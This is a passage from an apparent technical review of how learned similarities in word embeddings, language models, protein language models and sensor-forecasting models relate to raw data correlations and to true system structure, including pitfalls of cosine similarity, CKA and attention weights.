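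Gemma also reproduces the circle of months and the curve of years. In word embeddings, the other meaning of "may" pulls May off the circle. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, May moves back towards the circle from layer to layer. Word embeddings can't make this correction because they have only one list of numbers per word. The theorems cover only word embeddings, and the evidence for large models is mostly that their plots have the predicted shapes. Even for word embeddings, the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves correctly but usually does not predict their absolute sizes correctly.

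### Deleting the correlations between months

The circle of months can survive when the correlations between months are deleted. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the table, setting every month–month entry to the value for unrelated words, and factorised it again. With 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the original associations that the edit had erased.

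The explanation is that many other words also follow the seasons. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, meaning one that affects the data but is not itself recorded. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a peak time tᵢ and appears with probability

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

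where g is a bump with its maximum at zero and an average of zero over the year. Averaging over all t, and assuming that two words are independent once t is fixed, gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the two bumps overlap. The association of any two seasonal words therefore depends only on the interval between their peaks. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries, so with enough such words it hardly matters. Compression is essential here, because an embedding with as many numbers as there are words could simply have copied the blanks.

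Two further tests support this account. A table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) traces analogies such as king − man + woman = queen to a similar structure in the co-occurrence table. Those analogies also hold after the sentences containing the word pairs are deleted.

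If we set the correlation between Z and W to 0 in the four-sensor example, leave the rest of R unchanged and fit one number per sensor again, the dot product of Z and W is 0.53, because both still correlate with X and Y. A learned similarity can therefore exceed a pair's recorded correlation without any link between the two variables. A high S where R is low is some evidence that the variables share an influence, but not that one acts on the other.

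### The first steps of training a transformer

Word embeddings are a special case, since fitting pairwise associations is all they do. A transformer that predicts the next word has many other options. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, show that it nevertheless begins with the same kind of statistics. They analyse a transformer with attention layers only, whose weights start at or near zero. At first this model gives every word the same probability of coming next. The first correction at each position in the text raises the word that did come next and lowers the others. Added up over the whole text, the corrections to the output weights form the table

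B̄ᵢⱼ = P(i) · (P(j | i) − 1/V)

where P(i) is the share of word i in the text, P(j | i) is how often j directly follows it, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the weights start at exactly zero, the output weights after one step equal this table times the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

The value weights start to change at the second step. Their main term combines B̄ with a table of which words appear anywhere earlier in the text, which links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The queries and keys start to change at the third step, because attention has no effect until the values and outputs do. Their main term also depends on how interchangeable words are, based on the words that come before them.

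Im and colleagues tested these formulas on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories. With a low learning rate, the cosine between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998 during 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 by the end. In Pythia-1.4B, a full language model with published checkpoints, they compared the relations between words instead of the weights. The agreement was very strong early in training and then weakened, starting in the earlier layers.

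They also removed the predicted part from each set of weights in the small model. Removing it from the output weights raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 5.35 to 8.29. Removing it from any one layer's value weights raised the loss to between 6.2 and 6.5, but the loss never exceeded 5.37 when they removed it from the attention weights. Comparisons of attention with R therefore need caution, because attention weights can match the statistics of the data while contributing almost nothing to the predictions.

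*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds a similar match in real language models, where attention averaged over a large body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence. The statistics that matter depend on the training task. For next-word prediction they include which words follow which, and for a forecasting model they should include relations with future readings. This would fit Liu and colleagues' observation that attention maps in deeper layers look more like the correlations of the series to be predicted.

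### Only statistics, or real structure?

One can take these results to mean that the maps inside language models are "only" statistics. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the best evidence for this view. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the activity of Llama-2 models, and called what they found "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz ran the same analysis on word embeddings that are the same in every context. The table compares the representations on the places and people for which all of them were available. R² is the share of variation that the probe predicts.

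| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in a name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one list per place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Much of this accuracy comes from identifying the right country. A predictor given only each place's country reaches an R² of 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only about 0.35, while GloVe's hardly correlate at all. Some of the clues reflect writing habits. For instance, places further east have embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

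When Barenholtz trained the probes without one continent and tested them on it, every representation did worse than guessing the average location. This shows that the probes don't generalise, but it is weaker evidence about the representations. If places lie on a curved sheet, as Karkada and colleagues argue, a linear probe fitted to one part will be inaccurate elsewhere even when the layout is intact. Barenholtz concludes that successful probes can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one, and notes that larger models might do better.

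Storan and colleagues provide the best case for the opposite view, that the statistics carry real structure. Other researchers had found that language models, when asked about nearness in the sky, arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the positions match the real sky with an average cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled labels. Storan and colleagues then built embeddings from four old stargazing guides, about 131,000 words in total, and found an average cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled labels. They had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because stars close together in the sky tended to appear together in the text, so some match was likely. The selection is still informative, because a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long showed no such tendency, presumably because only the guides direct the reader from one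 star to its neighbours.

The two views are compatible. The model could recover the stars' actual positions in the sky from text alone because some writers describe neighbouring stars together, and its map is accurate only to the extent that they do. For sensors, the equivalent condition is that correlation falls steadily with distance along the pipes. Where this holds, a model that has learned only R will also match G.

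A shape can also suggest more than the model represents. The days of the week form a ring in language models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the ring behaves like seven separate states, and the space between them seems to carry no meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the model places Tuesday evening between Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a day by at most 6.3° around the ring, though neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and adding "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the model's activity along the ring towards the next day hardly changed the hour it predicted for a train, whereas an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

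A layout also doesn't show which things affect which. Co-occurrence within a window is symmetric, so a mirror image of the circle of months fits the table equally well, and the table doesn't specify that January follows December. A language model can learn that order from which words follow which, as in B̄, but the two words occur together partly because both depend on the season, as Z and W depend on Y.

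## Can a model recover more of a system than raw correlations show?

Some of the most striking demonstrations that a model has recovered a system's layout never check whether the raw correlations already contained it.

### Pixels and days without labels

Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2020), in *The Traveling Observer Model*, split small photographs into 1,024 separate variables, one for each pixel of a 32-by-32 image, and trained a model that had no information about where any pixel belonged. Each variable's embedding has only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane. At each training step the model receives a random subset of the pixels and predicts all 1,024. The prediction for pixel j is

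ŷⱼ = g(Σᵢ f(xᵢ, zᵢ), zⱼ)

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and zᵢ is its embedding. The network f combines the two, the model adds up the results for all the pixels it received, and the network g turns the sum into a prediction for the pixel with embedding zⱼ. All pixels share f and g, so only the embeddings distinguish one pixel from another.

The points started very close together. During training they spread out into a grid that put neighbouring pixels next to each other again, except that the border of the image formed a separate loop. Meyerson and Miikkulainen attribute this to the photographs, which show an object in the centre with background around it. In a second experiment, the variables were the minimum temperatures in Melbourne on ten consecutive days, and their embeddings formed a ring in the order of the days.

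To find out whether the positions helped with prediction, they also trained versions of the model with fixed embeddings. The table gives the test errors, where lower is better.

| Embeddings | Images (cross-entropy) | Temperatures (root-mean-square error) |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0.662 | 4.29 |
| Random | 0.660 | 4.27 |
| Learned | 0.591 | 3.32 |
| True positions | 0.590 | 3.37 |

Random embeddings give every variable its own label, but they hardly reduce the error. The learned positions do about as well as the true ones for images and slightly better for temperatures, so the model's predictions depend on the layout.

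None of these versions tests whether R already contained the layout, and it probably did. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a day's temperature is usually closer to the previous day's than to last week's. One could put the ten days in order by linking each day to the ones it correlates with most. The ring is also expected. As with the years in word embeddings, correlations that fall steadily with the interval produce slow waves, and plotting the two slowest waves against each other bends a line into an arc. Even the separate border could come from R, since border pixels often show the same background. A baseline to test this would place the pixels on the plane according to their correlations, fix them there and train the rest of the model. If its error were also about 0.59, the learned layout would add nothing to R.

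Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, because R contains no useful information there. Meyerson and Miikkulainen created 90 small classification tasks whose classes are concentric shells, with the first class at distance 1 from the centre, the second at distance 2, and so on. Each shell surrounds the centre evenly, so every feature has the same average in every class and zero correlation with membership of any class. The features don't correlate with each other either. A model trained on all the tasks together still classified 92.9% of the test points correctly, compared with 64.5% for models trained on one task each. The embeddings of the classes also lined up by distance from the centre, though less precisely for the outer shells. Ordinary correlations don't show this structure because they measure only straight-line relations. However, the tasks were designed to share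 one kind of organisation, and real datasets may not share one.

*Interpretable Multi-task Learning with Shared Variable Embeddings* (Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk, 2024) describes a search for common structure in 121 real classification datasets from medicine, engineering and other fields. Variables from different datasets never appear in the same table, so there is no correlation between them for a model to copy. The model embeds each input variable as a weighted mix of 128 shared embeddings, with attention setting the weights. To see what a shared embedding stood for, Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk drew one at random and listed the five variables most similar to it. In one draw, the five came from five different datasets, all classified under physics and chemistry. They included a measurement of a molecule's shape, the energy in a band of sound frequencies and a variable for identifying particles.

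As a control, they also picked sets of five variables at random. Only one of these sets had a majority from one subject area, the catch-all category "Other", compared with three out of five draws for the shared embeddings. A version of the model that concentrates attention on fewer shared embeddings was slightly more accurate (81.9% against 81.5%), but only one of its five draws had a majority.

Five draws are too few to rule out luck. The control also leaves open a less interesting explanation, that variables from the same field often have similar distributions. Physical measurements tend to vary continuously, for example, while many medical records contain only yes-or-no values. A control that matched variables by distribution could show whether the embeddings capture anything about what the variables mean.

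### Why correlated positions in a protein may not touch

The strongest evidence that a model can recover more than R shows comes from proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds so that distant parts of it come together. Biologists put the sequences of related proteins from many species into a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein per row and matching positions in the same column. Each column is a variable and each row is one recording. G is again the list of contacts between positions in the folded protein.

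Contacts leave traces in the alignment because evolution tends to preserve them. If a larger amino acid appears at one position, it may push the fold apart unless a smaller one appears at the position it touches, so the two columns change together over millions of years. *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences* (2017), a review, describes the idea of using these paired changes as more than 20 years old but hard to put into practice.

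Indirect correlation is a large part of the problem. If position 10 touches position 80, and position 80 touches position 45, then 10 and 45 will tend to change together even if they are far apart in the folded protein. X and Z in the four-sensor plant are correlated in the same way, entirely through Y. A real protein has hundreds of positions and many such chains, so a list of the most correlated pairs will mix contacts with pairs linked only through other positions.

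### Removing indirect correlations

Direct coupling analysis looks for the smallest set of pairwise preferences that could have produced all the correlations together. It usually fits a Potts model, a formula borrowed from the physics of magnets, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence a₁, …, a_L:

P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ))

hᵢ(a) measures how strongly position i favours amino acid a, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ(a, b) measures how strongly positions i and j favour having a and b together. Fitting adjusts these numbers until each amino acid, and each pair of amino acids, has the same frequency in the model as in the alignment. Two positions with zero coupling can still be correlated if couplings link them through other positions.

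A faster approximation treats each amino acid at each position as a yes/no variable, computes the covariance of every pair of variables and inverts the resulting table. For the four sensors, which are all standardised, the covariance table is simply R. Its inverse is:

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | −2.22 | 6.33 | −2.22 | −2.22 |
| Z | 0 | −2.22 | 2.78 | 0 |
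| W | 0 | −2.22 | 0 | 2.78 |

Off the diagonal, only the three real links remain, as with the partial correlations. Dividing a row by its diagonal entry and reversing the signs of the other entries gives the best linear prediction of that row's sensor from the other three. The first row gives X = 0.8 Y, with no weight on Z or W, and the second gives Y = 0.35 X + 0.35 Z + 0.35 W.

With proteins, the table is much bigger. A protein of 200 positions has 4,000 yes/no variables, and there may be too few related sequences to estimate all the covariances, in which case the table has no reliable inverse. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, use the common remedy of adding a small number to the diagonal first:

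W = −(C + (4.5/√N) · I)⁻¹

where C is the covariance table, N is the number of sequences and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To get one score per pair of positions, they take the square root of the sum of the 400 squared couplings and then apply the average-product correction. The added number blurs the result a little. If we add 0.1 to the diagonal of R in the four-sensor plant, the real links have entries of −1.15 and the other pairs −0.20. That is still a far wider gap than the one between 0.80 and 0.64.

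Inverting R adds no information, but it makes each entry depend on the whole table instead of on a single pair. A model that contains only the pair statistics of the data can therefore recover more of G than the individual correlations show.

### Attention and physical contacts

Protein language models train on millions of separate sequences, usually by hiding some amino acids and predicting them from the rest. The training data contains no folded structures. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues examined attention in five such models. For each attention head, they calculated what share of the attention weights above 0.3 linked amino acids that touch in the folded protein. In the best head of the largest model, ProtBert-BFD, the share was 63.2%, although only 1.3% of all amino acid pairs touch. They checked the result against a null model with shuffled attention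 weights.

They suggest that amino acids in contact depend on each other statistically, so one helps predict the other when it is hidden. They also call the analysis purely associative, meaning it doesn't show whether the model uses these weights. A shuffle test also can't rule out that attention just copied the correlations between columns.

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, tested attention against direct coupling methods, a much harder comparison. They combined the attention heads with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and fitted its weights on at most 20 proteins of known structure. They then scored pairs of positions at least 24 apart in each of 14,842 other proteins. From each protein they took the highest-scoring pairs, half as many as the protein has positions, and counted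 how many touch.

| Method | Correct contacts |
|---|---|
| mfDCA (couplings) | 43.5% |
| PSICOV (couplings) | 45.2% |
| Gremlin (couplings), from ESM-1b's training sequences | 43.1% |
| Gremlin, from larger alignments | 52.2% |
| TAPE attention | 14.0% |
| ProtBert-BFD attention | 45.0% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 38.1% |
| ESM-1b, heads weighted using 1 protein | 50.6% |
| ESM-1b, heads weighted using 20 proteins | 53.3% |

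ESM-1b does slightly better than the best coupling method, which already discounts indirect correlations, so its attention must contain more information about contacts than a copy of R would. The regression can't have learned this from the labelled structures alone, because one protein was enough to reach 50.6%. The TAPE model shows why the comparison with coupling methods matters. Vig and colleagues found that one of its heads placed 44.7% of its strong attention on contacts, but the model falls far behind all the coupling methods on the long-range contacts in this test.

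The training task helps explain ESM-1b's result. Rao and colleagues point out that Gremlin also learns by predicting one position from all the others, and that protein language models are trained on a generalisation of this task. In the four-sensor example, each row of the inverse is the same kind of prediction, and it gives no weight to indirect relations. When a model sees all the other variables at once, training favours ignoring the indirect ones, even if nobody designed the model to do so.

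This no longer holds when a model sees only some of the sensors. Suppose a model reads them in the order Z, W, Y, X and predicts each one from those before it. It has to predict W from Z alone, with a weight of 0.64, although the two are not linked. This may partly explain why Thorstenson found that the contact signal in attention largely disappeared in two protein models that read sequences in one direction. In the larger one, the best head found 19% of contacts correctly, compared with 68% for a model that reads in both directions. The models also differed in other ways, so Thorstenson treats the connection as an association.

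### A shared ancestor as a hidden common cause

Inversion can only account for variables in the table, which doesn't include a protein's ancestry. If an ancient protein happened to have a certain combination of amino acids at two positions, and a burst of new species inherited it, the combination will be frequent in the alignment even if the positions have no physical relation. Khatri, Levy and Haldane (2025), in *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families*, reduced this effect by discarding sequences until no two were more than 50% identical. For one family, this left 12,900 of 73,000 sequences.

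Khatri and colleagues then compared a Potts model with MSA Transformer, a neural network that takes whole alignments as input and has about 10,000 times as many parameters. They generated new sequences with each model and measured how well these reproduced the most common combinations of amino acids at randomly chosen sets of positions. In both protein families they studied, the Potts model came close to the highest score possible with so few sequences, and MSA Transformer scored lower. An earlier study had found the opposite. Khatri and colleagues reproduced its result but attributed it to training the Potts model on filtered sequences and testing it on unfiltered ones. When they used unfiltered sequences for both, the Potts model again scored higher, partly because it modelled correlations that come from ancestry.

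Their test concerns sequence statistics, not contacts, but it suggests that, for these families, pairwise couplings explain those statistics about as well as the data allow, so the larger model could improve on the couplings only slightly.

### Coupling statistics or folding physics?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the protein language model ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b, predicts contacts because it has learned how chains fold, which would mean it had captured a mechanism. They chose 18 variants of natural proteins, many of which lack pieces of the normal chain. One variant of human myoglobin is missing two helices that normally cover water-repelling parts of the protein. Without them, those parts would be exposed to water and the protein would be unlikely to keep its usual shape. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's representations, still gave the variant almost the same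 shape as in the complete protein, with a typical deviation of 0.81 ångströms. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, made the same kind of implausible prediction. Nobody had measured the shapes of these variants in the laboratory, so the predictions have not been proven wrong.

To find out what ESM-2 stores instead, Zhang and colleagues developed the slow substitution method mentioned earlier, which records how the model's predictions respond to each possible change of amino acid. This method recovers a Potts model's couplings exactly, so the two kinds of model can be compared directly. The couplings from ESM-2 resembled those from the inverted covariance, and the resemblance increased with model size up to about 150 million parameters. The ESM-2 couplings also identified contacts better, with 80% correct against 67% on 1,431 proteins.

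A second set of experiments tested how much of a protein the model needs to predict contacts. Zhang and colleagues hid everything except two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, then gradually revealed more. For segments close together in the chain, revealing about 16 amino acids on the outer side of each restored half of the predicted contacts. Revealing the same number at random places was about a third as effective. In one bacterial protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices with 13 extra amino acids on each side, but predicted the full contact with 14. Such jumps would be odd if the model calculated forces, but they make sense if it recognises a pair of familiar motifs and looks up how they usually fit together.

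A rough calculation supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that storing every coupling for all 20,000 known protein families would take 261 billion parameters, but storing only those between positions in contact would take 4 billion. ESM-2 stops improving much at about 3 billion parameters, which is close to the second estimate.

If the model looks up stored patterns, it should do worse on unfamiliar proteins. Thorstenson found that ESM-2's share of correct contacts was 30 to 36 percentage points lower on proteins that were unlikely to resemble any it had seen than on a standard benchmark. Some of the drop may be because these proteins are harder. But a version with almost five times as many parameters did hardly any better on them, which suggests that the larger model's advantage on the benchmark came partly from memory.

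Batra and Keluskar (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*. They renamed the amino acids by the same fixed rule in every sequence of a family. Renaming changes the letters in each column but not how the columns vary together, so inverting the covariance gives exactly the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its predicted contacts on average over nine proteins. For the small protein ubiquitin, ESM-2's share of correct contacts fell from 74% to 5%, while the share for the inverted covariance stayed at 32%.

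The damage depended on which amino acids were swapped. When Batra and Keluskar swapped only chemically similar ones, ESM-2 kept 66% of its contacts. To check whether the number of changes alone could explain the collapse, they compared two ways of altering the same 76 of 104 positions in the protein cytochrome c. Swaps between similar amino acids left 70% of the contacts in place, whereas random substitutions left about 1%. In another small protein, however, even swaps between similar amino acids destroyed most of the contacts.

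Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contacts don't prove that a model computes them from correlated changes. They are right about computation at inference time, but their result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. ESM-2 receives a single sequence, so it has no columns to compare and can only use statistics it stored during training. Those statistics are tied to the real names of the amino acids, so renaming makes them useless. A perfect simulation of folding would also fail the test, since a chain with its amino acids exchanged is physically a different molecule. The result for MSA Transformer is more surprising, because that model receives the whole alignment and could in principle work from the columns. It kept only 15% of its contacts, so it must also rely heavily on which amino acids are in its input.

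Explicit knowledge of shape seems to enter at a later stage. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) examined the part of ESMFold that turns ESM-2's output into a structure, and classified 91% of what that part represents about pairs of positions as geometric. For some relations between amino acids, this part raised the AUROC by up to 0.32 over ESM-2's embeddings alone. Unlike ESM-2, it was trained on known structures, so its training data included geometry.

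### When a useful model should depart from R

In proteins, S is closer to G than R is. But when a model is trained to predict, S can also differ from R for a reason unrelated to G, because a second input helps prediction only if it adds information the first doesn't provide.

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the temperature in a reactor from two of three sensors. Sensors A and B sit side by side. Each correlates with the temperature at 0.7, and they correlate with each other at 0.95. Sensor C correlates with the temperature at only 0.5, but it is uncorrelated with A and B. A alone accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in temperature. Adding B raises this to only 50%, since two sensors that each correlate at c with the target and at r with each other account for 2c²/(1 + r) of the variation. Adding C instead raises it to 0.49 + 0.25 = 74%.

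A model that can use only two sensors should therefore choose A and C. Its attention to B would be close to zero, although B correlates with the temperature more strongly than C does. This model would match R less well than one that used A and B, but its forecasts would be better. You also couldn't infer the physical layout from the low weight on B, since A and B are equally close to the reactor.

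In *Adaptive Sensing of Continuous Physical Systems for Machine Learning*, Köster and Uchida (2026) studied a model that chooses where to measure. They fed signals from eight systems, including a double pendulum and the chaotic Lorenz equations, into a simulated field that spreads like heat across a plate. The model had to predict each signal's next value from measurements of the field. The simplest version used fixed measuring points and fixed weights for combining the measurements. In a second version, a small neural network adjusted the weights at every step. In a third, the network also moved the measuring points.

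With fixed measuring points and weights, the error was about 0.1. Adjusting the weights reduced it to below 0.01, and moving the points as well reduced it to about 0.001. A network that received 16 fixed measurements as input and learned where to place its measuring points did better than one that received 256 but could not move its points. At fixed points, many pairs of measurements had correlations close to 1 or −1, so they were largely redundant. With learned positions, the correlations were much weaker, especially after each measurement was multiplied by its weight.

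Köster and Uchida think the less repetitive measurements probably explain the lower error. That can explain only part of the improvement, because adjusting the weights alone had already cut the error about tenfold while the measurements remained strongly correlated. Moving the points could also weaken the correlations on its own, since each series then combines readings from many places. A more direct test would be to train the network to choose points with either high or low correlations and compare the errors.

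## What makes the similarity scores misleading?

A flawed comparison can produce a high score for a model that has learned nothing about the system, or a low score for one that has learned a good deal. The flaw can be in the model's similarities, the data correlations, or the method used to compare them.

### Cosines that training leaves open

Many models make predictions from dot products of embeddings, but researchers then compare the embeddings by cosine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that these cosines can be arbitrary. Their example is a recommender system, which predicts how much each user will like each item. Each user and each item has an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the prediction is the dot product of the two embeddings.

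If we double the first number in every user's list and halve the first number in every item's list, the changes cancel and all predictions stay the same. In general, let P hold the users' lists and Q the items' lists, one per row, and let D be a table with any nonzero numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

(PD)(QD⁻¹)ᵀ = PDD⁻¹Qᵀ = PQᵀ

But the angles between the items change. The table shows one user and two items before and after we double the user's first number and halve the second.

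| | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0.6 |
| After | (2, 1.5) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 5 and −1 | −0.6 |

Both versions fit the data equally well, but the items look similar in one and opposed in the other.

Training usually adds a penalty on large numbers, called regularisation, and whether the scale is free depends on the form of the penalty. If it applies to the product of the two parameter tables, rescaling doesn't change the penalty, so training doesn't favour any one scaling. In linear models, this form has the same effect as dropout, which hides random inputs during training. If the penalty applies to each table separately, as in weight decay, it changes with the scaling. In the example, the squares of all the numbers add up to 20 before the rescaling and 16.25 after it. One scaling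 has the lowest penalty, which makes the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity.

The effect is most extreme when each item has as many numbers as there are items. Under the first kind of penalty, one permitted scaling then gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. With fewer numbers per item, the effect is milder but still large. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three ordinary choices of scaling gave the same predictions but very different cosines between items.

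This problem affects models of measured variables that multiply two separate lists. Attention scores, for example, come from multiplying queries and keys. Rescaling the two in opposite directions leaves the attention map unchanged but changes the cosine between two sensors' keys. The embeddings in the table EEᵀ don't have this problem, because the same list appears on both sides and can't shrink on one while growing on the other. Deng and Hooi's model is also partly protected, because it uses cosines to pick each sensor's neighbours, so changing the cosines would often change its forecasts.

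The remedies Steck and colleagues suggest include training the model on cosines and comparing its predictions instead of its embeddings. For example, one could compare two users' rows in the predicted table, which no rescaling can alter. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers often have different penalties.

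### Common and rare items

The cosine between two items can also depend on how often they occur in the training data. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) using BERT, a language model that represents a word with a different list of numbers in each sentence. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences containing the same word, which experts had labelled as having the same meaning or different meanings. They predicted "same" when the cosine exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% as the same, but the cosine threshold predicted "same" for only 25%.

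A frequent word seems to get low cosines because its lists are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contained all ten lists. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, but frequency still helped predict the radius after controlling for the number of meanings. When the lists cover a larger region, fewer of them lie within a given angle of another word.

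Subtracting the effect of frequency doesn't solve the problem. On a second dataset, in which people rated similarity from 1 to 10, Zhou and colleagues predicted the ratings from the cosines and other features. Adding frequency raised the share of variation they could predict from 44.3% to 44.6%.

Sensors in a plant usually all report equally often, but a hospital monitor may record heart rate every minute while a laboratory runs a particular blood test once a week. A model that keeps one fixed list of numbers per variable can't have the spread that Zhou and colleagues found, so the bias may take a different form. The list for a rare measurement would probably stay closer to its random starting point and so have low cosines with all the others. It is safer to compare pairs of variables only with pairs of similar frequency, and to shuffle labels only within groups of similar frequency.

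### Random networks that look alike

Two networks can get a nearly perfect similarity score without having learned anything. Cui and colleagues made two different random networks by twice adding strong random noise to all the parameters of a trained image network, ResNet-18. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 small photographs. The original network and a copy trained further on similar photographs scored only 0.95, though they should have much more in common.

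The reason is that a random layer still turns similar images into similar lists of numbers. Both networks therefore inherit the similarities among the photographs. This is the effect that Cui and colleagues remove by regression. If K is a network's table of similarities and K⁰ the table for the raw images, the remainder is

dK = K − αK⁰, where α = Σ KᵢⱼK⁰ᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

When the remainders replaced the original tables, the random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's fell to 0.72, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected.

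Cui and colleagues also checked how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored clearly above random pairs. In the fourth of the network's eight blocks, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how they had made the random networks, while the corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block onwards, neither version identified more than a few. In another test, they trained a language model further in one of four languages, expecting it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between the scores and the similarity of the languages was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after. The correction hardly helped to identify networks with similar accuracy on distorted images (0.145 instead of 0.139). It removes only a linear effect of the inputs, and they suspect that the effect is more complicated in deep layers.

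The same problem arises when comparing S with R in models like iTransformer, which compute each variable's list from its recent history. Random weights roughly preserve the angles between long series, so even an untrained copy would probably produce an S that resembles R. The researcher should therefore also score an untrained copy and count only the trained model's improvement over it. This baseline matters less for models like Deng and Hooi's, because their embeddings start as random numbers unrelated to the data.

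Untrained models have misled brain researchers too. In an influential study, researchers found that untrained language models predict people's brain activity surprisingly well, and took this as a sign that the transformer design itself may be brain-like. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* and found that simple variables, mainly the position of the words and the rate at which they appeared, fully accounted for the untrained models' success.

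CKA can also be high by chance when there are few items and the embeddings are long. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports high scores in this case even for pairs of random tables. Gröger and colleagues derive how this chance score grows with the ratio of numbers per item to items. For two independent random tables with n items and d numbers per item, it is about d/(n + d). Fifty sensors with 64 numbers each would score about 0.56 by chance, and a thousand sensors would score about 0.06. A correlation over the off-diagonal entries avoids this bias because its average over all possible shuffles of the labels is exactly zero.

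### High attention, little influence

In 2019 two papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the words in order, carrying information from each word to the next, and attention then weights the positions. The rank correlation between the attention weights and the output's sensitivity to each word averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Jain and Wallace also searched for other weights that would give the same output. In one negative review, attention highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" led to practically the same prediction.

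Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text without changing the model, whereas a real model has to compute its weights from the text. A second possible explanation also doesn't prove the first one wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained models with equal weights on all words. On a set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention was unnecessary there, so that dataset can't settle the dispute. On hospital notes of possible diabetes patients, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

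They also gave the learned weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to attend to different words. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that they measure each word's influence on a given prediction.

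Part of the disagreement may arise because the model mixes its inputs before applying attention. When Jain and Wallace's model instead processed each word separately, the rank correlations on the same two datasets rose to about 0.65. A recurrent network mixes neighbouring words, so the weight on one position applies to more than one word. Transformers also mix their inputs from layer to layer. In a deep layer, the weight between sensors Z and W connects two representations that may both already contain information about Y.

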